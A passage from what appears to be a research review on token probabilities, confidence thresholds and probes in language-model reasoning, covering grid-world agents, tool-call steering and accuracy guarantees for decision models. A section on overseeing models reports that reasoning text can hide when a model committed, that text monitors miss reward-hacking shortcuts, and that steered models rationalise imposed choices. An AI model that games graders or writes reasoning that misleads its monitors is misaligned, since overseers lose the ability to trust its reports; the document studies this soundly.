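Forced answers measure certainty about the final answer. Other studies use the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning itself.

Thoria and colleagues used these token probabilities to look for committed failures, in which a model commits early to a wrong path. They calculated p_max, the margin, entropy and two related measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, and trained a classifier to predict wrong answers. They inferred early commitment when the opening tokens predicted failure better than the whole text did, which happened in 14 of 23 combinations of model and task. In the other nine, the whole text predicted failure best, a pattern they call "persistent uncertainty".

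The evidence for two kinds of failure is weak. Across the fourteen combinations, the advantage of the opening tokens averaged only 0.013 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the classifier picks out failures. Thoria and colleagues report that all fourteen advantages were positive, which would have a probability of 0.00006 by chance, but they put combinations in this group because the advantage was positive. They also chose the best of several openings, so some advantage would appear by luck. Better prediction from the opening tokens doesn't show that a model had fixed its answer there, because later text can also add noise to the averages.

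Grünefeld and colleagues tracked how uncertainty changes during a response, using its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely the uncertainty followed a straight line. They calculated these for the committal and distributional measures and for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, each applied to both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave 30 features. A logistic regression on these features predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on grade-school mathematics.

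With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC was 0.801, but a solution to a grade-school problem may not be much longer than that. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 and were close to chance for two of the five models. All five models were small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

In these experiments, wrong responses tended to have higher uncertainty from the beginning, and it fell less as they went on. Most of the power to predict whether a response was correct came from uncertainty about the next token, not about the eventual answer. These findings are consistent with the results on premature confidence, because a model can have little uncertainty about each next token while its forced answer is still changing.

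### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

People who oversee models often read their reasoning for signs of doubt or bad intentions. A model may begin a sentence with "wait", "but" or "check" after it has settled on an answer, even though such words seem to show that it is still deciding. Scalena and colleagues counted how often sentences began with such words before and after the commitment boundary. The frequencies were similar, and no word became consistently more or less common after the boundary in all three models.

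Frequent expressions of doubt in a response suggest that the answer was less settled at some point, but they don't show when. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from start to finish, and 4.5% in the rest. But these steps didn't reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction.

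A model can still be deliberating when a probe's confidence in its answer is high. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, it at first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2. After the model had considered all the options, the probe gave this answer a probability of 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

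Reading the text alone can also miss the reason for a choice. In the experiments with hints and faulty graders, GPT-4o tried to identify shortcuts by reading the reasoning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, was 0.60 to 0.64 for a small Qwen model on mathematics. Detection based on early confidence scored 0.73 to 0.91.

A model may even write reasons to fit a choice imposed by someone else. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they steered the activations to reverse this decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

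## Agents choosing actions in a grid world

Agents also reason before they act, so researchers can track the probability of each possible action, as they do for answers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent moving through a small maze and tests whether the agent's moves fit the information it has about the maze.

The maze is a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. A locked door blocks the route to the goal, so the agent must first walk over a key, which it picks up automatically. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall or the locked door leaves it where it was. The prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but not its earlier moves. This is all the information the model needs, and a planning program can work out the best moves at every step.

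The model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each move. For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, and added an ending that forced a choice. This gave 98,310 readings, each rescaled over the four moves.

### How the preference forms

The model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The early values partly reflect a bias towards moving right. Before any reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.66 when it was "right" and 0.14 when it was "up" or "down".

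Okcu and colleagues count a preference as settled at the earliest reading after which the leading move never changes. The leading move changed 6.0 times on average before that point. The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning overall, 32% for the shortest quarter of the chains of thought, and 60% for the longest quarter. The chance that the leading move would change by the next reading fell gradually, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. This change was less abrupt than the commitment boundary in question answering.

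In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify where the text announced the move. The preference settled before the announcement in all but one of them (99.87%), by a median of 523 tokens. However, their definition tends to place announcements late, because an announcement had to be a concluding sentence that named the eventual move, and no later sentence could name a different one. A sentence concluding "up" didn't count if a later sentence explained why "left" would fail.

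The text usually discussed possible moves before the preference settled. It first mentioned a move as a candidate at a median of 30% of the way through, and the preference settled before that mention in only 37% of decisions.

### Switches after a high probability

A later switch follows 8.9% of the individual readings in which the eventual move already has a probability above 0.9. This percentage counts readings, not whole decisions. An observer following the reasoning live couldn't calculate it, because it requires knowing the model's final move.

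The figure counts only switches that the model later reversed. In every decision, the most probable move at the last reading was the one the model made, so if that move had stopped being the most probable earlier, it must have become so again. In all of these cases, an observer who trusted the high probability would have correctly predicted the model's move.

But the observer would also see high readings for other moves, which must later lose the lead. Suppose that 1,000 readings are above 0.9, and that 900 of them favour the eventual move and 100 favour another. A switch follows about 80 of the 900 and all of the 100, or 18% in total. If a share w of the high readings favour another move, the overall rate is

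w + 0.089(1 − w)

The rate for a live observer is therefore at least 8.9%, and the chance of predicting the wrong move is w.

Averaging over readings can also make stopping the reasoning at the first high probability look safer than it is. No switch can follow once the preference has settled, so every later reading above 0.9 lowers the share of high readings that are followed by a switch. If a chain of thought has one reading above 0.9 before the preference settles and nine afterwards, a switch follows only 10% of them, but a rule that stopped at the first would stop before the preference had settled.

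### Walking into a known wall

A model can choose a bad move even when it has the information to avoid it. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model separately whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time. They had selected these decisions because they were failures, so the examples don't show how often this happens. A separate question may also bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move.

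To measure such mismatches across many decisions, they define the belief-action gap, R. It is the expected value that the agent gives up by making its move instead of the best single move under its beliefs:

R = max_b E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the agent's move, b is any of the four moves, and s is a possible state of the maze. T(s, b) is the state that results from move b, and g is how much the agent values that state. E is the average over all possible states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each.

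For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that there is a wall to its right. Moving up leads to a cell worth 4. Moving right leads to a cell worth 5 if the way is clear, but a wall would keep the agent in its current cell, which is worth 1. The expected value of moving right is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 4 − 1.4 = 2.6.

If the agent were instead 90% sure that the way was clear, moving right would have an expected value of 4.6. If it then moved right and hit a wall, its gap would still be zero, because the error would be in its belief and not in how it acted on that belief.

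Okcu and colleagues had to estimate the model's beliefs and values. They used probes to estimate its beliefs about the agent's position, the key and the door, and looked for the values that made its observed moves most probable. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after.

Yet the beliefs that the probes decoded became less precise. Their entropy rose by 40%, and for states the probes had not been trained on, the most probable position was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. A model can therefore strongly prefer one action even when its beliefs about the world, at least as measured by probes, are imprecise or wrong.

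Both changes may have other explanations. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for the two conditions. On new states, these values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Values that fit the moves better will tend to give a smaller gap, even if the agent is no more consistent. The probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model can look up the agent's position without representing it clearly at those tokens.

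Asking the model directly avoids the need for probes. In 45 decisions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model at many points whether each of the four sides had a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The answers were 82.8% accurate before the preference settled and 83.0% afterwards. In a slightly larger set, the leading move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect at only 14 of those points. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

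So most changes of preference did not happen because the model corrected its view of these facts or got them wrong. But choosing a good move also requires planning a route, and the preference may have changed as the model worked out what would happen several moves ahead.

### The gap in other tasks

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar "knowing-doing gap" in simpler choices. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, they had models calculate a score for each option in a repeated-choice game, then compared the highest-scoring option with the one the model chose.

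The gap also appears when models decide whether to use a calculator or a search tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic questions, four small models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often predict from the activations whether the model needed the tool, and many mismatches occurred when the probe's confidence was close to 100%. But the probes were trained on the correct labels, so they may have picked up information that the models did not use.

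Reasoning can narrow this gap too. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how often models correctly judged that they needed a tool but acted wrongly, and how often the reverse happened. The two rates differed by 42.58 percentage points for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and by 1.96 for the reasoning version.

Newer models can also recognise a problem and still respond badly. In Deb and Krishnan's *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port, affected supply and demand. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84% to 88% of these problems, usually within a week. Two of the four still did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that did not use any of the warning signs. The models sometimes ordered too little and sometimes spent more on protection than it was worth.

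### Changing the reasoning text

Okcu and colleagues tested what determines the move by combining the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. In 396 such pairs, the forced choice mostly followed the inserted reasoning. The move from that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally chosen with the prompt.

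A single sentence could also change the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct, then forced an answer. The table covers 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move beforehand | Forced choice switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
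| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

In this experiment, choices with a higher top-token probability were harder to reverse, but even at 0.95 or more, one added sentence reversed most of them. Probabilities also tend to be higher later in the reasoning, when there is more text to outweigh the added sentence. After Okcu and colleagues accounted for position in the reasoning, the correlation between probability and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18.

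A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the suggestion mattered. However, the model had to answer immediately after reading the suggestion. If it had kept reasoning, it might have checked the grid and rejected the suggestion.

### Changing the activations

Edits to the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how concentrated the action probabilities were. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens, in one layer, with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

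Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success predicting whether a model would call a tool. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

In the grid world, by contrast, the move the model eventually chose had an average probability of only 0.34 before any reasoning. The best move depends on a route that the model has yet to work out. A request often shows whether a tool would help, so early predictions about tools may reflect the request more than a decision. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a text encoder given only the request could identify the right tool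 about as well as a reading of the model's activations.

To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference in activations between requests that led to a tool call and requests that did not. They added or subtracted 4 to 30 times this difference throughout the prompt and the response. They put the share of decisions flipped at 7% to 79%. With the strongest steering and 100 cases for each figure, the results were:

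| Model and requests | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and called the tool. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

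### Why steering worked better for tool calls

The location of the edit could explain much of the difference. In the grid-world experiment, the forced ending came after the 12 edited tokens, so the model predicted its move from a later, unedited position. The edit could affect the move only if attention carried its effect to that position.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-8B at the position from which it predicts its first token. They ran the model without reasoning, on coding requests where changing a verb such as "write" to "discuss" stopped a tool call. Editing one layer at that position reversed the decision in every test pair. The edit was less reliable in long customer-service conversations, where it prevented 36.7% of calls and induced 70.0%.

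A short edit may also miss information elsewhere in the text. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that models store conclusions at several positions after the relevant fact and use them later. Updating the stored activations for the fact alone barely affected the decision, but recomputing those for the text that followed changed it completely. Similarly, conclusions from earlier in the reasoning could outweigh changes to its last 12 tokens.

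Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model while it was writing its reasoning. The steering could therefore have affected the model's choices by changing the text, which the transplant experiment shows can strongly affect a choice. Their results for Qwen3-4B support this explanation, because steering had a larger effect with reasoning on. On When2Call, the strongest steering prevented 49% of calls with reasoning on and 18% with it off, and induced 62% and 29%, respectively.

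The number of options seems less important. Wu and colleagues steered models among 15 tools, again by editing the last position of the prompt, and got the intended tool for 56% to 78% of pairs. The method failed on tools with nearly the same meaning, such as sending an email and sending a message.

The model gpt-oss-20b can be steered, although Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because its design would have required a different technique. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) moved its rate of tool calls from 0% to 100% by adding a single direction at every position. They had to bypass the reasoning in models that reason first.

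Okcu and colleagues had no direction already known to control moves in gpt-oss-20b, so their weak result in the grid world could come from using the wrong direction or from adding it in the wrong place. Adding the same direction at the position that predicts the move would help distinguish these explanations.

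## Systems that act on the top probability

Software often has to make small choices about text, such as which department should receive a message or whether an agent's planned tool call is valid. In 2026, several developers released decision models for this purpose. A caller sends a situation, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. If the highest probability, p_max, is high enough, the software acts on that option without further checks. Otherwise it asks a person or a stronger model, or lets the model reason before answering.

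### A gate at 0.9

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models label the options with letters and apply softmax only to those letters' logits, so p_max is normalized over the options rather than the full vocabulary. Three of the models, called AutoThink, use p_max to decide whether to reason.

If p_max is at least 0.9, AutoThink returns its answer at once. If not, it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, reads the letter probabilities again and combines the two readings:

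p_final = 0.25 p_before + 0.75 p_after

In one example, a company's policy is to escalate data-export requests under a legal hold to a human reviewer unless they cover fewer than 100 records. For a request covering 8 records, the model first gave escalation a probability of 0.567 and approval 0.408. It then reasoned for 159 tokens, found the exception and gave approval 0.995. The final probability of approval, the correct answer, was a weighted average of the two approval probabilities: 0.25 × 0.408 + 0.75 × 0.995 = 0.848.

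Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on DecisionPivot, their own benchmark of 7,800 generated questions. Most come in pairs that differ in a single detail, which changes the answer. The largest model answered 39% of the questions directly and got 96% of those right. On the rest, its accuracy was 57% before reasoning and 93% after. Reasoning corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94.

Combining the readings also limits the final probability. If reasoning changes the first choice, the new choice had a probability of at most 0.5 in the first reading, so its final probability is at most 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.875. A program that acts only on final probabilities of 0.9 or more would send every changed answer to a person, including the 1,783 corrections.

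Zhuang and colleagues chose the weights to make the probabilities accurate on held-out questions, not to get the most answers right on DecisionPivot. With these weights, the 9-billion-parameter model answered both questions of a pair correctly 59.9% of the time. The second reading alone would have given 61.5%.

### Errors above the gate

The largest model answered 39% of the questions directly, about 3,040 in all, and never reconsidered those answers. About 120 of them were wrong. Another 360 or so errors remained among the questions it reasoned about, so roughly a quarter of its final errors had passed the gate.

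Reasoning about every question might not have helped much. When p_max was below the gate's threshold, reasoning corrected 87% of the wrong answers and made 3.5% of the right ones wrong. At the same rates, it would have corrected about 105 answers above the threshold and made about 100 wrong. The real rates there could differ, since right answers with a high p_max are probably less likely to change. On a separate set of held-out questions, the 9-billion-parameter model was no more accurate when it reasoned every time than when it used the gate.

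Wrong answers that pass the probability threshold matter more when a system has a strict error limit. With a limit of 5%, software could accept about half of the answers from the two larger AutoThink models, but only 2% of those from the smallest. Some of the smallest model's most confident direct answers were wrong, so accepting only answers it had reasoned about raised its share to 23%.

Choosing among several answers can also make a calibrated probability misleading. Zhuang and colleagues used a decision model to judge responses written by other models. Responses that it scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 92% of the time, but only 78% of the time when they were the highest-scoring of 32. Picking the highest score favours responses that the decision model has overrated by chance, and a question is probably hard if the best of 32 responses scores only 0.85.

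Across 184 settings, calibrating the probabilities on the selected answers, instead of on all answers, reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 20.5 percentage points to 2.7. On new datasets, gaps of up to 6.1 points remained.

### Promising a level of accuracy

*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an independent audit from October 2026, examines two other decision models, Jev and Laya. Jev is a closed model available through an API, and Laya is a small open one. The audit used Jev 1.13 and five versions of Laya, two of them fine-tuned on Portuguese examples. Its main test used 2,000 requests to a voice assistant, in both Portuguese and English. Each question offered the right interpretation of the request and four wrong ones.

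In Portuguese, Jev got 94.7% right, the released versions of Laya 73% to 74%, and the fine-tuned versions 95.5% and 97.3%. Across both languages, p_max separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 1.00 means at least 0.995. Of the 728 Portuguese answers it gave at 1.00, 724 were right, and the reported probability cannot distinguish the four errors from the right answers.

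The audit then tested accuracy guarantees, for example that at least 95% of the answers the software accepts will be right. A simple way to try to meet such a guarantee is to use the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in a graded sample are right. That threshold only just meets the target on the sample, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it.

Two safer methods require a margin:

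- The Beta rule calculates how high the true accuracy is likely to be, given the sample. It uses the lowest threshold at which that accuracy exceeds the target with 95% probability. If 95 of 100 accepted answers are right, the rule can be confident only of about 90%, so the threshold fails. Even with no errors, it needs 58 accepted answers to promise 95% and 298 to promise 99%.
- Learn then Test starts from the highest threshold and works down, stopping at the first that fails a statistical test. Its promise fails for at most 5% of samples, provided that later questions resemble the sample.

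The audit compared the methods in 190 combinations of model, data and target, with thousands of random samples for each. A method counted as broken if its guarantee failed in clearly more than 5% of samples. The simple method broke in 147 combinations, the Beta rule in one (with six unclear), and Learn then Test in none. The table shows the averages.

| | Jev | Laya, released | Laya, fine-tuned |
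|---|---|---|---|
| Promise failed: simple method | 29.0% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| Promise failed: Beta rule | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Promise failed: Learn then Test | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Accepted per 1,000: simple method | 659 | 277 | 737 |
| Accepted per 1,000: Beta rule | 494 | 162 | 686 |
| Accepted per 1,000: Learn then Test | 478 | 89 | 652 |

The safer methods leave more answers for people to review, and reviewing the least certain answers first is the most useful. In Portuguese, sending Jev's least certain 10% of answers to a person would catch 32 of its 53 errors, or about one error for every three reviews. Reviewing the next 10% would catch about one error for every six reviews.

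The guarantee is also fragile. On about 3,000 new requests from the same collection, the accuracy of one fine-tuned Laya fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. Its 99% guarantee then failed for 30% of samples, even with Learn then Test.

### Other languages, typing errors and new subjects

With a threshold set in English, Jev reached the promised 95% accuracy on accepted answers in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the test. Its calibration error was at most 0.03 in all 51, so good calibration did not ensure that accuracy. In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were correct, so a drop of more than 1.2 percentage points was enough to miss the target.

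Typing errors had a similar effect. In one English test, typos and missing punctuation lowered Jev's accuracy from 96.1% to 94.8%, and the promise failed for 75% of samples.

A high p_max also did not show that an answer was robust. The audit searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and these typos changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's answers. Half of the changed answers had a probability of about 0.9999 or more before the typo. In English, the model read "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993, but took "open temprature" as a request to play music. Ordinary typos would do less damage than these, and the audit did not run this search on Jev.

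Removing words from a request shows the same problem. The fine-tuned Laya had a top probability of 0.997 on one request, where it depended almost entirely on one word, and 0.9999 on another, where removing any single word made no difference. Some of its certainty came from having learned which answers were common in its training data. Given the options without a request, it still chose the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

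When the subject changed, the same probability corresponded to a different accuracy. Jev's calibration error was 0.02 on the Portuguese requests and 0.17 on tweets about finance. When asked whether the next value in a series of numbers would rise, Jev was right 54.0% of the time. Always answering "rise" would have been right 52.2% of the time, and a standard forecasting formula 67.3%.

### Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

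A threshold can also determine when a model stops reasoning. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, interrupt the model after every 1,000 tokens of reasoning and make it write a trial answer. They define certainty as the lowest token probability in that answer. If the certainty reaches the threshold, the model stops and gives the answer. Otherwise it continues reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens.

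The score for an answer depends on how the system combines the token probabilities. If an answer has five tokens at 0.95 each, the minimum and the mean are both 0.95, but the product is 0.77. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, the mean is 0.83, the minimum is 0.50 and the product is 0.49. The mean can stay high even when one digit has a low probability, and a single wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong.

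Nogueira and colleagues argue that a product of token probabilities can also hide a doubtful token, but the product can never exceed the smallest probability, so it is the stricter measure. However, it falls as answers get longer, so one threshold treats short and long answers differently. The difference was small here because trial answers had at most four tokens, so a minimum token probability of 0.99 guarantees a product of at least 0.96.

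They tested three models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 64 runs per problem. With a threshold of 0.99, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved an average of 13.98 problems, compared with 14.31 without early stopping. Early stopping saved just over two million tokens in total, or about 1,000 per run.

The same threshold can be used to abstain. Nogueira and colleagues scored each model by subtracting a penalty for every wrong answer, and their scores imply these averages for the 30 problems:

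| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, always answering | 14.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 14B, threshold 0.99 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| Phi 4, always answering | 22.2 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Phi 4, threshold 0.99 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The threshold removed nearly half of Phi 4's wrong answers with little loss, but very few of DeepSeek's. With one point deducted per wrong answer, DeepSeek scored 6.91 when stopped at 11,000 tokens and −0.78 at 31,000. The later score may include some answers that never reached the threshold, because Nogueira and colleagues kept those for comparison with full-length runs. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall is due to false certainty.

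### Choosing questions and choosing answers

Systems also use certainty to choose which of several answers to keep. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They found that certainty predicted which questions a model would tend to get right much better than it predicted which of the model's answers to the same question were right.

One of their measures was the logarithm of p_max, averaged over the whole response. When a model answered two questions with different success rates, this average was higher for the question it got right more often 65.9% of the time. Between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the average was higher for the right one only 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The gap between the logits of the first and twentieth most probable tokens did better, at 74.0% and 61.5%. Results were higher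 for the first comparison partly because it includes questions that a model always or never gets right. Without those questions, the logit gap's result fell from 74.0% to 66.6%.

The average certainty over a whole response also depends on how the response is written. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation tend to have higher certainty than words, and the later pieces of a split word have higher certainty than the first. A response with more formulas can therefore score higher without being more likely to be right. Leaving the later pieces of words out of the average did not reliably help.

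The position of the tokens also matters. The first 1,000 or so carried most of the information about which questions a model would get right, while information about which answer was right was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the start of each response to decide how many responses to generate, and the last 500 tokens to weight the responses in a vote. Their method reached 79.54% overall accuracy with 82.4% fewer tokens than a simple majority vote among 256 responses, which reached 78.71%.

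*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses between reasoning steps instead of complete answers. It samples two to eight versions of the next step and keeps the one the model is most certain about. Small Qwen and Llama models did better on mathematics problems with this method than with greedy decoding.

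Their measure, self-certainty, differs from p_max in that it compares the whole distribution with a uniform one. It depends heavily on how improbable the least likely tokens are. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.29, 0.009, 0.001) have the same p_max, but self-certainties of 0.43 and 1.92. The second distribution scores higher even though its runner-up is much closer to the top token.

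### When the answer token repeats a conclusion

After a model writes out its reasoning, the answer token may only need to repeat the conclusion already in the text. In the data-export example, the reasoning ended with the word "approve", so the top probability of 0.995 that followed may measure little more than how reliably the model turns that word into the matching letter.

Several results are consistent with this. Nogueira and colleagues found that average certainty rose from between 0.2 and 0.4 early in the reasoning towards 1.0, and kept rising after the number of right answers levelled off. Phi 4 solved the same average number of problems at thresholds of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, as one would expect if its certainty jumped from low values to nearly 1. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a study of mathematical reasoning, also found that single-token probabilities can be highly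 saturated and poorly calibrated. Patterns in the token probabilities over the whole reasoning were more reliable.

Saturation varies between models, as Müller's team also found. The smallest AutoThink model's first confidence reading was well calibrated, but after reasoning its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. For the two larger models, both readings were within 1.5 points of accuracy.

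None of these results proves that the models were copying, because a model that has worked out the right answer should also be certain of it. A direct test would be to change the conclusion in the text and measure p_max again. If p_max stayed near 1 for the new answer, it would be measuring agreement with the text. Dalton's addition experiment was similar, since the answers followed reasoning towards a wrong total, but it recorded only the answers, not their probabilities.

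### Access, settings and versions

A caller can use a threshold only if the provider returns probabilities. Open models give access to the whole distribution, but some commercial providers have returned only the 20 most probable tokens. Access can also differ between models from the same company, so a caller has to check the documentation for that specific model.

If a provider hides the probabilities, a second model can read the reasoning and supply its own, as Nogueira and colleagues suggest. These probabilities measure the second model's certainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the reasoning.

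Rounding also limits thresholds, because about three quarters of Jev's answers had a probability of exactly 1.00 and no threshold could separate them. In the audit's tests of a 99% promise, the Beta rule often found no qualifying threshold, so the software accepted nothing.

Temperature changes p_max, so a threshold applies only at the temperature used to choose it. Fine-tuning changes the correction a model needs. With two options, a reading of 0.90 from the multilingual Laya would correspond to 0.78 after temperature scaling. After the model was fine-tuned on Portuguese requests in the audit, the same reading would correspond to 0.85.

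Repeated runs can give different probabilities. In the audit, Jev answered the same questions three times. It gave the same answer 99.3% of the time, but only about 95% of its probabilities stayed within 0.01. Such small changes matter only for answers close to the threshold. Long reasoning can vary much more because of rounding, so Nogueira and colleagues saved each chain of thought once and tested every threshold on the same text.

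The software used to run a model can also change its answers. Zhuang and colleagues ran their models in several programs and number formats. With 8-bit numbers on Apple computers, the top choice matched the reference in at least 99.5% of cases. With 4-bit numbers, it matched in 96.3% to 97.5%. A guarantee with a margin of about one percentage point can't safely allow for that much disagreement.

A new version of the model raises the same problem. Jev's developer introduced version 1.14 within weeks of the audit's first tests. The two versions gave the same answer to 98.6% of the Portuguese requests and 99.1% of the English ones. Even if every changed English answer had gone from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by 0.9 points, less than the 1.2-point margin above the 95% target. The margin for a 99% target would have been much smaller. The audit used version 1.14 only to study explanations,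 so it did not test whether the old thresholds still worked. A caller can test this by running the same marked questions through both versions before switching.

### Checks before relying on a threshold

The marked questions should come from real use of the system, so that they include the languages, typing errors and subjects it encounters. The caller should run them through the whole system, including any reasoning or selection among answers, and set the threshold on the final output.

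Answers given directly and answers given after reasoning need separate checks. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, Zhuang and colleagues set a threshold for the smallest AutoThink model, targeting 5% errors. About 28% of the accepted answers that the model gave after reasoning were wrong. This can be missed in an overall error rate when the model answers most questions directly.

After launch, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Answers sent to people for review can't replace this sample, because the system selected them for their low confidence. The sample must be large enough to reveal a problem quickly. In the audit's simulations, a monitoring system checked 5% of accepted answers, or about 25 in every 500 decisions. After a change that made the model less accurate, the system typically started retraining 1,900 to 2,800 decisions later.

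Setting a new threshold after every 500 decisions worked better but required far more reviews. For two kinds of harmful change, accuracy among accepted answers was still below 95% in 37% and 21% of the periods that followed, compared with 94% and 96% when the model and threshold were left unchanged.

For some tasks, no useful threshold exists. When Jev rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, 45% of its 20 most confident answers were right, and no method in the audit could guarantee 90% accuracy on any of the claims. When the six levels were merged into the simpler choice of true or false, between 95% and 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right, so software could have handled about a tenth of the claims alone on this simpler question.
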